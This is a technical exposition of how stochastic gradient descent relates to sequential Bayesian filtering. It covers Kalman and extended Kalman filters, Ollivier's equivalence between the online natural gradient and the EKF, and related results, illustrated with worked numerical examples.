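# Gradient descent as approximate sequential Bayesian filtering

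## Bayesian updating one observation at a time

Bayesian filtering estimates an unknown quantity from observations that arrive one after another. It starts with a probability distribution over the quantity and revises it after each observation, without returning to earlier ones. Stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, has a similar structure. It starts with initial values for the network's parameters and adjusts them after each example or small batch. The two calculations coincide in a few simple models, but in a neural network they can match only approximately, and it is hard to determine how closely.

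### Bayes' rule, applied repeatedly

Call the unknown parameter θ and an observation y. The prior, p(θ), is a distribution that expresses the available knowledge of θ before any data. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability that the model gives to the observation if θ is the true value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution over θ once the observation is in:

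p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". A constant that does not depend on θ rescales the right-hand side so that the total probability is one.

With n observations that are independent of one another given θ, the joint likelihood is a product, and the posterior given all of them is

p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p(θ) p(y₁ | θ) p(y₂ | θ) ⋯ p(yₙ | θ)

This is the full posterior, which can also be computed one observation at a time. After y₁, the posterior is proportional to p(θ) p(y₁ | θ). Using that as the prior for y₂ and applying Bayes' rule again gives a posterior proportional to p(θ) p(y₁ | θ) p(y₂ | θ). Each further observation multiplies in one more factor, so after n steps the result is exactly the posterior that a single calculation on all the data would give, the product above. The order of the observations doesn't matter, because factors can be multiplied in any order.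 Särkkä and Svensson (2023) state both results in their standard textbook, *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*.

The argument requires θ to stay fixed while the data come in, and every step to be exact and pass on the whole distribution. *Streaming Variational Bayes* (Broderick, Boyd and colleagues, 2013) writes the scheme in a form that makes the effect of inexact steps clear. An algorithm takes the previous posterior and a minibatch (a small group of observations) and returns a new posterior, which serves as the prior for the next minibatch. If the algorithm applies Bayes' rule exactly, the whole sequence of updates is exact too. For most complex models, it can return only an approximation. Every prior after the first is then slightly wrong, and Bayes' rule no longer guarantees that the final result matches the full posterior or that the order of the data doesn't matter.

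### A mean and three observations

The simplest case is estimating a single unknown mean θ. The prior is N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation equals θ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 1. The observations are 2, 1 and 3.

Write m and P for the mean and variance of the current belief. The prior contributes a factor exp(−(θ − m)²/2P) and the observation a factor exp(−(y − θ)²/2σ²). Multiplying them adds the exponents, and the sum of two quadratics in θ is another quadratic, so the posterior is again Gaussian. Matching coefficients gives its variance P′ and mean m′:

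1/P′ = 1/P + 1/σ²

m′ = m + (P′/σ²)(y − m)

In the first line, each observation adds 1/σ² to the precision (the inverse of the variance), whatever the observation's value. The second line moves the mean towards the observation by a fraction P′/σ² of the error. Here is the calculation in both orders.

| Order | Observation | Error | Step size | Mean after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
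| Forward | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Forward | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Forward | 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1/4 |
| Reverse | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| Reverse | 1 | −0.5 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| Reverse | 2 | 0.67 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1/4 |

The two routes have different intermediate posteriors but end at the same one, with mean 1.5 and variance 1/4. Updating on all three observations at once also gives this posterior, since the precision is 1 + 3 = 4 and the mean is (0 + 2 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5. The prior acts as one extra observation with the value 0.

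Each of these updates is also a step of gradient descent. If the loss on an observation is half the squared error, ½(y − θ)², its slope at the current mean is −(y − m), so a gradient step with learning rate η moves the mean to m + η(y − m). This equals the Bayesian update when η is P′/σ², the posterior variance after the observation divided by the noise variance. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) gives the same ratio for many parameters, with matrices in place of the two variances.

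The learning rate reflects the uncertainty in the belief, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 as the belief narrows. This schedule gives each of the three observations a final weight of 1/4. If the rate stays at 1/2 instead, the estimate ends at 2 when the observations are processed in forward order and at 1.625 in reverse. The result of gradient descent with a fixed rate therefore depends on the order of the data even in this small problem, where the exact Bayesian answer does not.

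### Many parameters: the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is this calculation for linear Gaussian models with any number of parameters. θ becomes a vector, and an observation is a weighted sum of its entries plus noise, y = Hθ + noise, where the row vector H holds the weights. The mean m becomes a vector too. The variance becomes a covariance matrix P, with the variance of each parameter on the diagonal and the covariances between parameters elsewhere. For a fixed θ the update at step k is

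Pₖ⁻¹ = Pₖ₋₁⁻¹ + HₖᵀHₖ/σ²

mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + (1/σ²) Pₖ Hₖᵀ (yₖ − Hₖmₖ₋₁)

With one parameter and H = 1, these are the formulas of the worked example. With more parameters, P also has off-diagonal entries, and an example with two parameters shows their effect. Both parameters start at N(0, 1), independently, and the noise variance is 1. The first observation is of their sum and has the value 2. Both means move to 0.67, and the parameters become negatively correlated, so if one is larger than expected, the other is probably smaller. The second observation is of the first parameter alone and also has the value 2. The mean of the first parameter rises to 1.2, and the mean of the second falls to 0.4, although this observation did not involve the second parameter. An ordinary gradient step on the same observation would leave the second parameter unchanged, because the slope in that direction is zero.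 The filter changes it because the covariance matrix stores what earlier observations implied about combinations of parameters.

Duran-Martin shows that in linear regression, the recursive mean after one pass through the data equals the ridge regression estimate, which is the least-squares fit with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The penalty strength is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. In a simulation with two parameters, the recursive estimates move towards the ridge values and reach them at the last data point, where the error on held-out data also matches that of ridge regression.

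Rudolf Kalman published the filter in 1960 as a solution to a least-squares problem, and within a few years others had recognised it as an instance of Bayes' rule. Engineers mostly track things that move, so the general form includes a prediction step before each observation. In this step, the filter predicts how the unknown quantity has changed and adds a matrix Q to the covariance to allow for unpredictable drift. This added variance is called process noise. With Q = 0 and no movement, only the update above remains. This is the setting for estimating fixed parameters, and the only one in which the order of the data is sure not to affect the final estimate.

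Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, so the extended Kalman filter replaces the model h(θ) with its tangent at the current mean, h(m) + H(θ − m), where H is now the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. It then applies the Kalman update as if the tangent were the model. The method dates from the Apollo programme, which used it to estimate a spacecraft's trajectory from angles between celestial bodies. In 1988, Singhal and Wu proposed using it to train neural networks.

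Linearisation can make the extended Kalman filter's result depend on the order of the observations. Suppose the model predicts θ², the prior is N(1, 1), the noise variance is 1, and the observations are 2 and 1. The filter ends with a mean of 1.19 and a variance of 0.078 if it processes them in that order, and a mean of 1.22 and a variance of 0.111 in the opposite order. The results differ because the first update determines the point at which the filter linearises the model for the second. The exact posterior does not depend on the order, and it is not Gaussian. Särkkä and Svensson say that Gaussian approximations in general are wrong in most practical situations and that there is no practical way to control the error.

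### Gradient descent and the natural gradient

Stochastic gradient descent keeps no covariance. For a probabilistic model the usual loss on an observation is the negative log-likelihood, ℓ(θ) = −ln p(y | θ), and the procedure is

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − ηₖ ∇ℓₖ(θₖ₋₁)

where ∇ℓₖ is the gradient of the loss on the k-th example or minibatch and ηₖ is the learning rate. "Stochastic" refers to the use of a random sample of the data at each step in place of all of it. Compare the filter. Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, proves that the extended Kalman filter's update of the mean is also a gradient step on the newest observation, except that the posterior covariance matrix Pₖ multiplies the gradient. (The noise variance, a separate factor in the worked example, is now inside ℓ.) Plain gradient descent has a single number in the place of that matrix.

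A single learning rate scales the gradient equally in every direction in parameter space, so the result depends on the arbitrary choice of units. For example, replacing θ with φ = 10θ doesn't change the model. But the gradient with respect to φ is ten times smaller, and any change in φ changes θ by only a tenth as much, so the same learning rate moves θ a hundred times less. Ollivier also points out that encoding black and white pixels as 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1 can affect how well a network learns.

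The natural gradient removes this dependence by measuring each direction against the information that the data carry about it. The measure is the Fisher information matrix,

J(θ) = E[∇ln p(y | θ) ∇ln p(y | θ)ᵀ] = −E[∇² ln p(y | θ)]

The expectation E is over outcomes y drawn from the model's predictions at θ, rather than over the outcomes that actually occurred. The second expression is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood. If the curvature is high in some direction, a small change to θ in that direction changes the predictions a lot, so one observation provides a lot of information about θ in that direction. For the mean in the worked example, J is 1/σ² = 1, which is the amount each observation added to the precision.

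A natural gradient step multiplies the ordinary gradient by J⁻¹. Under the change of unit above, J shrinks by a factor of 100 and J⁻¹ grows by the same factor, so the step in θ is the same as before. Since a network's J depends on the inputs, an online version must keep a running average of J as data arrive. In the worked example, natural gradient steps with learning rates 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 reproduce the posterior means. Ollivier proves an exact match of this kind with the extended Kalman filter for a much wider class of models.

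Neither method is practical for a large network in its full form. The covariance matrix and the Fisher matrix each have one entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion parameters, so any method that runs at scale must use a compressed approximation of the matrix. The filter also needs a separate backward pass for each component of the output.

### One pass through the data

A filter uses each observation only once, which is efficient and also necessary for a correct Bayesian posterior. If we run the worked example through the same three numbers again, using the first posterior as the new prior, the variance falls from 1/4 to 1/7 and the mean rises from 1.5 to 1.71, as though we had made three new observations with the same values. Gradient descent therefore corresponds most closely to filtering in single-pass training, where each example is used for only one update.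 This is also called one-pass, single-epoch or online training, an epoch being one full pass through the data.

Revisiting data is less of a problem for a procedure with a fixed target. Broderick and colleagues contrast their streaming method with stochastic variational inference, which sets the total number of data points in advance and scales up each minibatch to represent the full dataset. It can pass over the data once or many times because it always approximates the same final posterior, but it does not provide a posterior for the data seen so far. Gradient descent can be seen as minimising one fixed loss, in which case repeated passes are harmless in principle, or as learning from a stream, in which case they count the same evidence more than once.

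*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers trained most large language models for a single epoch before 2024 and have since turned to repeating their limited stock of high-quality text. The developers of OLMo 3, for example, capped repetition at four to seven passes. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) also describes multi-epoch training as prevalent, mainly because developers give their best data extra weight. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) expect the supply of data to soon replace computing power as the limit on pretraining, so the trend will probably continue.

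The single-pass picture therefore applies less widely, but it is not obsolete. In the simplified model that Yang and colleagues analyse, training with little reuse follows the one-pass theory closely, and overfitting becomes a concern only as reuse grows. When they trained small language models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word), the loss on held-out text kept falling for roughly 9 to 14 epochs before it rose. Training a model once on most of its data and several times on a favoured portion is close to filtering for most of the data, but not for the repeated portion.

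Even if training makes a strict single pass through the data, the larger difficulty is establishing in what sense, and how closely, it can follow a posterior. In the linear Gaussian case, the exact calculation carries forward a mean and a full covariance matrix, while a training run keeps only one parameter vector and perhaps some running averages of its gradients. In a neural network, the exact posterior doesn't even have a compact description like a mean and covariance.

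## The exact equivalence between the extended Kalman filter and the online natural gradient

The correspondence with filtering is exact for one training algorithm, an online form of natural gradient descent. Ollivier proved that this algorithm produces the same parameter values after every observation as an extended Kalman filter that estimates the fixed parameters of a probabilistic model. The model can be a neural network of any size and shape. The theorem shows that the two algorithms are equivalent, but neither computes the right posterior outside linear Gaussian models.

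### The theorem and its conditions

The online natural gradient keeps a parameter vector θ and a running estimate J of the Fisher information matrix. When observation number t arrives, with input uₜ and outcome yₜ, the algorithm updates J and then θ:

Jₜ = (1 − γₜ) Jₜ₋₁ + γₜ Fₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ Jₜ⁻¹ ∇ℓₜ(θₜ₋₁)

Fₜ is the Fisher information matrix for this one input, at the parameters θₜ₋₁. The number γₜ sets how much weight the running average gives to the newest matrix, and ηₜ is the learning rate.

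Write mₜ and Pₜ for the mean and covariance of the extended Kalman filter after t observations. Ollivier's theorem has these conditions:

- The parameters are fixed, and the filter adds no process noise.
- The distribution of the outcome belongs to an exponential family, and the network's output is the mean parameter of that family.
- The learning rate and the averaging rate are both 1/(t + 1).
- The natural gradient updates J before θ, as above.
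- Both algorithms start from the same parameters, and J₀ is the prior precision P₀⁻¹.

Then, for every t,

θₜ = mₜ and Jₜ = Pₜ⁻¹/(t + 1)

An exponential family is a set of distributions of the form p(y) ∝ λ(y) exp(β·T(y)). Its members share the function λ and the list of summary numbers T(y), and differ only in the coefficients β. The mean parameter is the expected value of T(y). For a Gaussian with known variance, T(y) is y itself and the mean parameter is the ordinary mean. For an outcome coded 1 or 0, the mean parameter is the probability of a 1, and for a choice among several classes it is the list of class probabilities. The condition therefore covers regression with squared error and classification with the usual log loss, including a language model's prediction of the next token. It excludes, for example, a network that outputs a mixture of several Gaussians. It does not restrict the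 layers that compute the output.

Ollivier extended the filter slightly to include discrete outcomes. The standard version measures the error as the outcome minus the prediction, but a class label such as "cat" can't be subtracted from. The extended version uses T(y) minus the prediction, where T(y) has a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. For Gaussian noise, the extended filter is the same as the standard one.

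### The derivation

The usual formulas for the filter don't look like gradient descent. Let m and P be the mean and covariance before an observation, and m′ and P′ those after it. At m, the filter computes the prediction ŷ, the error e = T(y) − ŷ, the matrix H of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the parameters, and the covariance R of T(y) under the prediction. The update is

K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

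P′ = (I − K H) P

m′ = m + K e

The matrix K, which engineers call the Kalman gain, converts an error in the prediction into a change in the parameters.

To bring out the gradient, multiply both sides of the first formula by the bracket. This gives K H P Hᵀ + K R = P Hᵀ, or K R = (I − K H) P Hᵀ. By the second formula, the right-hand side is P′Hᵀ, so if R is invertible,

K = P′ Hᵀ R⁻¹

This relation also turns the covariance update into a sum. The product of P′ and P⁻¹ + HᵀR⁻¹H is (I − K H) + K H, which is the identity matrix. Therefore

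P′⁻¹ = P⁻¹ + Hᵀ R⁻¹ H

Each observation adds a matrix to the precision, as in the linear Kalman filter. Engineers know this version as the information filter.

For the mean, substituting for K gives m′ = m + P′HᵀR⁻¹e. The derivation needs the exponential family at this point, because in such a family R⁻¹e is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the prediction. Take a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability p. The log-likelihood is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and its derivative is (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), the error divided by the variance. Multiplying by Hᵀ applies the chain rule and gives the derivative with respect to the parameters, which is −∇ℓ. So

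m′ = m − P′ ∇ℓ(m)

The filter takes a gradient step on the newest observation and scales it by the posterior covariance.

The matrix HᵀR⁻¹H that the filter adds to the precision is exactly the Fisher matrix F. The gradient for an outcome y is −HᵀR⁻¹e, and F is the average of this gradient times its transpose over outcomes drawn from the model's predicted distribution. That average is HᵀR⁻¹ E[e eᵀ] R⁻¹H, which equals HᵀR⁻¹H because E[e eᵀ] is R by definition.

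After t observations, the precision is therefore P₀⁻¹ + F₁ + … + Fₜ, and Jₜ is the average of these t + 1 matrices. So Jₜ = (t/(t + 1)) Jₜ₋₁ + Fₜ/(t + 1), which is the update rule for J with γₜ = 1/(t + 1). Since Pₜ = Jₜ⁻¹/(t + 1), the filter's step is a natural gradient step with learning rate 1/(t + 1). The two algorithms agree at the start because the theorem sets J₀ to P₀⁻¹. If they agree before an observation, they evaluate the gradient and the Fisher matrix at the same point, so they also agree after it.

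The proof supplies a dictionary between the two algorithms.

| Extended Kalman filter | Online natural gradient |
|---|---|
| Mean mₜ | Parameters θₜ |
| Precision Pₜ⁻¹ | Fisher average times t + 1 |
| Covariance Pₜ | Learning rate times inverse Fisher average |
| Prior precision P₀⁻¹ | Initial Fisher matrix J₀ |
| Prior with the weight of c observations | Learning rate 1/(t + c) |

In the last row, the learning rate falls as 1/(t + c) instead of 1/(t + 1), and P₀⁻¹ is c times J₀. When c is large, the parameters move away from their starting values slowly because the prior is narrow. All the rates in the table give every observation full weight. Larger rates correspond to a filter with fading memory.

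The dictionary also yields practical suggestions, such as how to set J₀. Developers often draw a network's initial weights from a Gaussian whose variance is one divided by the number of connections entering the neuron. If that Gaussian is the prior, J₀ should be a diagonal matrix whose entry for each weight is that number. Ollivier reports that this choice seemed to work well in small experiments, but did not test the suggestions systematically and warns that the approximations needed in large networks may override them.

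### One observation, computed both ways

Logistic regression is the simplest model that the theorem covers and the linear Kalman filter does not. In this example, the model has two weights θ = (θ₁, θ₂) and predicts label 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·u)) for an input u. The weights start at (0, 0), and the prior covariance is the identity matrix I. The first input is u = (1, 2), and its label is 1.

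At the starting weights, p is 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the variance of the label is R = p(1 − p) = 0.25. The derivative of p with respect to the weights is H = 0.25u = (0.25, 0.5). In the usual filter formulas, H P Hᵀ + R is 0.3125 + 0.25 = 0.5625, and the gain is (0.25, 0.5)/0.5625, or about (0.444, 0.889). Multiplying the gain by the error gives the new weights, (0.222, 0.444).

The natural gradient starts with J₀ = I. The gradient of the loss is (p − 1)u = (−0.5, −1), and the Fisher matrix for this input is p(1 − p)uuᵀ = 0.25uuᵀ. At t = 1 both rates are 1/2, so J₁ is half of I + 0.25uuᵀ:

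| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| J₁, row 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| J₁, row 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Inverse of J₁, row 1 | 1.778 | −0.444 |
| Inverse of J₁, row 2 | −0.444 | 1.111 |

Multiplying the inverse by the gradient gives (−0.444, −0.889). A step of 1/2 against this direction gives (0.222, 0.444) again. The filter's precision is I + 0.25uuᵀ, which equals 2J₁, as the dictionary requires. Updating the weights before J would have used J₀ and given (0.25, 0.5), so the order of the updates matters.

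The second observation has input (1, 0) and label 0. The model now predicts 1 with probability 0.555, and the gradient is (0.555, 0). The filter and the natural gradient both move the weights to (−0.183, 0.546). As in the earlier Kalman example with two parameters, the second weight changes even though its component of the gradient is zero, because both algorithms retain the first observation's evidence about θ₁ + 2θ₂.

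In this model neither algorithm has to invert a matrix. de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2020), in *Stochastic Online Optimization using Kalman Recursion*, write the covariance update for logistic regression and its relatives as

P′ = P − α P u uᵀ P/(1 + α uᵀP u)

where α is p(1 − p) in the logistic case. For the first observation this gives P′ = I − uuᵀ/9, which is the inverse of I + 0.25uuᵀ. The cost per observation grows with the square of the number of weights.

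### Why the match is exact at every step

The proof of the theorem doesn't require many observations or an estimate near the optimum, because every line is an equation about a single update. Ollivier motivates the theorem with a large-sample argument that does require both conditions and gives only an approximate version of the result. After a large number t of observations, the posterior is usually close to a Gaussian whose precision is about t times the Fisher information, so a gradient step scaled by the covariance is close to a natural gradient step with learning rate 1/t.

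The identity depends on how the algorithm defines Jₜ, which averages Fisher matrices from different inputs, each evaluated at the weights the algorithm had when that input arrived, not at the current weights. In the example, the first observation contributed 0.25uuᵀ. At the weights (0.222, 0.444), the same input would contribute only 0.186uuᵀ, but neither the natural gradient nor the filter recomputes the earlier term, so Jₜ and the filter's precision matrix contain the same outdated information. A natural gradient method that recomputed the Fisher matrix at each step would produce different weights from the filter's, and would approach them only as the weights settled.

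Several recent papers state weaker results because they compare the filter with that recomputed matrix. *Bayesian Natural Gradient Fine-Tuning of CLIP Models via Kalman Filtering* (2025), which adapts a model that matches images with text, describes the Kalman step as a close approximation to the natural gradient direction at the current parameters. *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026) assumes that the covariance already equals the inverse Fisher information, and describes the match as exact only in the limit of small observation noise. A calculation with one parameter shows that the learning rate is missing from this comparison. If the prior variance equals the inverse Fisher information of a single observation, the new observation doubles the precision, so the Kalman step is exactly half of the full natural gradient step at any noise level. This factor of one half is the learning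 rate 1/(t + 1) at t = 1. *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (2026) rederives the equivalence to train a network as measurements arrive, and correctly identifies the scaling matrix as the inverse of the total accumulated Fisher information.

The identity also breaks when an implementation replaces F with the empirical Fisher matrix, which is the gradient for the outcome that actually occurred times its own transpose. Many implementations do this to avoid a separate backward pass for each component of the output. In the first step of the example it makes no difference, because both labels had probability 0.5. In the second step, the coefficient would be 0.555² = 0.308 instead of 0.247. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, argues that the empirical version is considerably less useful as a measure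 of curvature. Using an outcome drawn at random from the model's prediction takes the same amount of computation and gives the right matrix on average, though not at every step.

De Vilmarest and Wintenberger draw the same distinction between the filter and the Online Newton Step, a well-known optimisation method. That method adds the squared slope of the loss to its matrix, whereas the filter adds the curvature. The Online Newton Step also needs a step size and a search region, which the filter does not need because the prior and the accumulated precision determine the size of each step.

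### Identical algorithms, approximate posterior

The extended Kalman filter and the online natural gradient can give identical results that both differ from the exact posterior. In the logistic example, the exact posterior after the first observation is proportional to the Gaussian prior multiplied by 1/(1 + exp(−θ·u)). The observation gives information only about the score s = θ₁ + 2θ₂, so comparing distributions over s is enough. Under the prior, s has mean 0 and variance 5.

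| Belief about s after the first observation | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.41 | 3.01 |
| Extended Kalman filter and natural gradient | 1.11 | 2.22 |
| Gaussian update with averaged curvature | 1.47 | 2.93 |

The filter's mean is too low and its variance is too small. Part of the error in the mean arises because the filter approximates the peak of the posterior, which is at 1.18 and lies below the posterior mean because the distribution is skewed. The error in the variance arises because the filter evaluates the curvature at s = 0, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25, and uses that value everywhere. The average curvature over the prior is only 0.141.

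The last row of the table uses that average. It follows a method by Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024), in *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)*, which applies the natural gradient to a different object. Ollivier's theorem concerns a gradient with respect to the network's parameters, with the Fisher matrix of the network's predictions. Jones and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the numbers that describe the belief, such as its mean and precision, with the Fisher matrix of the belief itself. They start from the prior and take one step with learning rate 1 on the expected log-likelihood. For a Gaussian belief, the update is

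P′⁻¹ = P⁻¹ + E[∇²ℓ(θ)]

m′ = m − P′ E[∇ℓ(θ)]

where E averages over the belief before the observation. Jones and colleagues show that replacing these averages with values from a linear approximation at the mean gives back the extended Kalman filter, including Ollivier's version for exponential families.

They also prove that their single step is exact Bayesian inference when the prior and likelihood are conjugate, meaning that Bayes' rule keeps the posterior in the same family as the prior. For example, with a beta prior on a coin's unknown bias, the update only adds up the observed outcomes and counts them. A Gaussian belief about a network's weights is not conjugate to the network's likelihood, so the step is an approximation in that case.

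For a linear model with Gaussian noise, all these methods give the same result as Bayes' rule. *Natural Gradient Bayesian Filtering* (2026) attributes this to the curvature of the loss, which in this case is the same at every parameter value. Evaluating the curvature at the mean is therefore equivalent to averaging it over the belief, and one natural gradient step reproduces the Kalman update.

Averaging helped in the logistic example, but it may not help in large models. For a neural network, nobody can compute the averages exactly, and estimating them from random draws adds noise and computation. In experiments with networks, Jones and colleagues found that the linear approximation improved both accuracy and speed. The extended Kalman filter may therefore be a sensible approximation in practice, but the theorem doesn't measure its error. The theorem implies only that whatever is true of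 the filter, including its errors, is also true of the natural gradient.

### Earlier links between the two methods

Singhal and Wu (1989), in *Training Multilayer Perceptrons with the Extended Kalman Algorithm*, treated a network's weights as the unchanging state of a system. They proposed this in 1988, two years after the paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients. Plain gradient descent with backpropagation could take thousands of passes through even a small dataset. They tested small networks on assigning 1,000 random points in a plane to regions. In one test the regions formed the XOR pattern, in which diagonally opposite quadrants share a label. Gradient descent never found these regions, while the Kalman method found them from 6 of 10 random starting points with three hidden units and from 9 of 10 with four. The Kalman method needed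 fewer passes in every case.

These results are weak evidence about Bayesian filtering. Singhal and Wu allowed up to 2,000 passes through the same points, which counts each point many times, and they lowered the assumed noise from one pass to the next. The experiments showed that the Kalman formulas make a good optimiser, but didn't test whether the covariance described the remaining uncertainty. Singhal and Wu wrote that for nonlinear systems the filter "is not optimal", and that its estimates are conditional means only in a loose sense.

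Ruck, Rogers and colleagues (1992), in *Comparative analysis of backpropagation and the extended Kalman filter*, showed that backpropagation is a degenerate form of the filter. Backpropagation is plain gradient descent, which replaces P′ in the equation m′ = m − P′∇ℓ with a single number. On two image-recognition tasks with laser radar, it needed about a thousandth as many arithmetic operations as the filter. Chandran (1994), in *Comments on "Comparative analysis of backpropagation and the extended Kalman filter"*, derived the same result much more simply by writing the Kalman gain in another form.

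*Incremental Least Squares Methods and the Extended Kalman Filter* (Bertsekas, 1996) came closest to the later theorem, for models with squared error. The Gauss–Newton method fits such a model by replacing it with its tangent at the current estimate, solving the resulting linear least-squares problem and repeating. Bertsekas showed that one pass of the filter through the data differs from one Gauss–Newton iteration only in that the filter linearises the model for each data point at the newest estimate, rather than at the estimate from the start of the pass. For linear models this makes no difference, and both methods solve the problem in one pass.

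Bertsekas also studied the filter when it cycles repeatedly through a finite dataset and carries its matrix over from one pass to the next. The step size shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of passes. Under mild conditions, the estimates approach points where the gradient of the total squared error is zero. The proof makes no assumption about how the data were generated. Repeated passes can therefore optimise well, regardless of their effect on the covariance.

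Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, proved that online natural gradient learning is Fisher efficient. In the long run, a learner that sees each example once estimates the parameters as accurately as the best method with access to all the data. This is easy to understand in filtering terms, because a filter without process noise keeps the full weight of every observation. *Adaptive method of realizing natural gradient learning for multilayer perceptrons* (2000) made the method more practical by updating an estimate of the inverse Fisher matrix directly, and presented this as a generalisation of adaptive Gauss–Newton algorithms.

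Martens warns that caveats severely limit where Amari's result applies, and that even where it applies, it may not describe a realistic number of steps. Martens also shows that on convex quadratic problems, plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate reaches the same long-run accuracy if one averages its successive parameter values. So long-run efficiency isn't evidence that an algorithm tracks a covariance. The advantage of the natural gradient on such problems is that it can depend less on a poor starting point, which matters when steps are limited.

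By the late 1990s the pieces of the equivalence were available, and the information filter was textbook material. Ollivier calls the remaining steps relatively direct, but found no earlier work that explicitly identified the two algorithms with each other.

### Networks with an internal state

So far, each prediction has depended only on the parameters and the current input. A recurrent network also carries an internal state sₜ from one step to the next, sₜ = Φ(sₜ₋₁, θ, uₜ), and reads its prediction from that state. Changing θ then affects a prediction directly and also through every earlier state. Real-time recurrent learning is a classical algorithm that keeps track of both effects. It maintains a matrix G, the derivative of the current state with respect to the parameters, and updates it by the chain rule:

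Gₜ = ∂Φ/∂θ + (∂Φ/∂s) Gₜ₋₁

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by θ at each step. With θ = 0.5, the state is 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two. The recursion gives G₁ = 1 and then G₂ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. G₂ is the derivative of θ² at θ = 0.5, and the algorithm computed it without storing the earlier states.

Ollivier applied the extended Kalman filter to the parameters and the state together, with initial uncertainty only in the parameters and no process noise. Under the same condition on the output distribution, this joint filter is exactly a natural gradient method that takes its gradients from real-time recurrent learning, again with learning rate 1/(t + 1). Real-time recurrent learning stores the derivative of the state with respect to the parameters in the matrix G. The filter's covariance between the state and the parameters is G multiplied by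 the covariance of the parameters.

When an observation changes the parameters by Δθ, the filter also changes the current state by GΔθ, to bring it closer to what it would have been under the new parameters. The usual training algorithms leave out this correction, and Ollivier saw no clear effect from it in small experiments. The correction is accurate only to first order, because G combines derivatives computed at different parameter values.

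The amount of computation required limits the use of this result. G has one entry for every pair of a state variable and a parameter, and in a standard recurrent network the work per step grows with the square of the number of parameters. Developers usually prefer to backpropagate through a limited number of past steps, which takes less computation. Where real-time recurrent learning is feasible, however, using a natural gradient as well adds little computation, since updating the inverse Fisher matrix from a single sampled outcome per step takes work of the same order.

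### Systems that move

The theorem for fixed parameters shows that the online natural gradient is an extended Kalman filter for a quantity that does not change. It does not cover most filters, which track a changing quantity. *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (Ollivier, 2019) extends the equivalence to these filters by treating the quantity's trajectory as the parameter.

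The position and velocity of a ball in flight keep changing, but its trajectory as a whole is fixed. If the law of motion is known, the position and velocity at any one moment determine that trajectory. Each possible trajectory determines the probability of each possible series of measurements, so the trajectory can play the role of θ. ("Trajectory" here means the path of the tracked system, not the path of a network's weights during training.) Ollivier proved that online natural gradient descent over trajectories gives the same estimate of the current state as the extended Kalman filter. If the state never changes, the trajectory is constant, and the earlier theorem follows as a special case.

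The equivalence is exact only under two conditions. First, the process noise must be proportional to the filter's current covariance. Zero noise meets this condition and corresponds to a learning rate that falls as 1/t. Engineers often choose another form, such as equal noise in every coordinate, but this depends on the coordinate system and so can't match the natural gradient direction, which is the same in all coordinates. Second, the algorithm must describe the path by its state at the current time, which means changing coordinates at every step. This condition is needed because the result of a finite step depends on the coordinates used.

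An earlier interpretation of the filter used Newton's method, which uses the actual curvature of the loss instead of the Fisher matrix. In a linear system, each Kalman update is one Newton step over the whole path. In a nonlinear system, this equivalence fails after the first inexact step because it assumes that the previous estimate was an exact minimum. The natural gradient interpretation doesn't need this assumption, but Ollivier points out that it doesn't prove that the extended Kalman filter converges. The standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent assume independent observations from one distribution, and successive measurements of a moving system don't satisfy that assumption.

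## Diagonal posteriors and the optimisers used in practice

The extended Kalman filter and the online natural gradient can be the same algorithm, but both need a matrix of d² numbers for a network with d parameters. For a small image classifier with 57,722 parameters, that is 3.3 billion numbers, or about 13 gigabytes at four bytes each. With 648,010 parameters, the matrix needs 1.7 terabytes. Optimisers in common use store only one or two extra numbers per parameter. Adam, for example, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. A Gaussian belief without correlations is just as compact, since it has one mean and one variance per parameter. Several researchers have therefore interpreted Adam and its relatives as Kalman filters with a diagonal covariance matrix.

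### What a diagonal belief keeps and loses

Suppose two parameters have independent N(0, 1) priors, and we observe their sum as 2, with noise variance 0.1. The exact update adds 10 to every entry of the precision matrix, giving 11 on the diagonal and 10 off it. Inverting this matrix gives each parameter a variance of 0.52 and a correlation of −0.91 between them. The sum now has a standard deviation of about 0.3. The difference between the parameters still has a variance of 2, because the observation carries no information about it.

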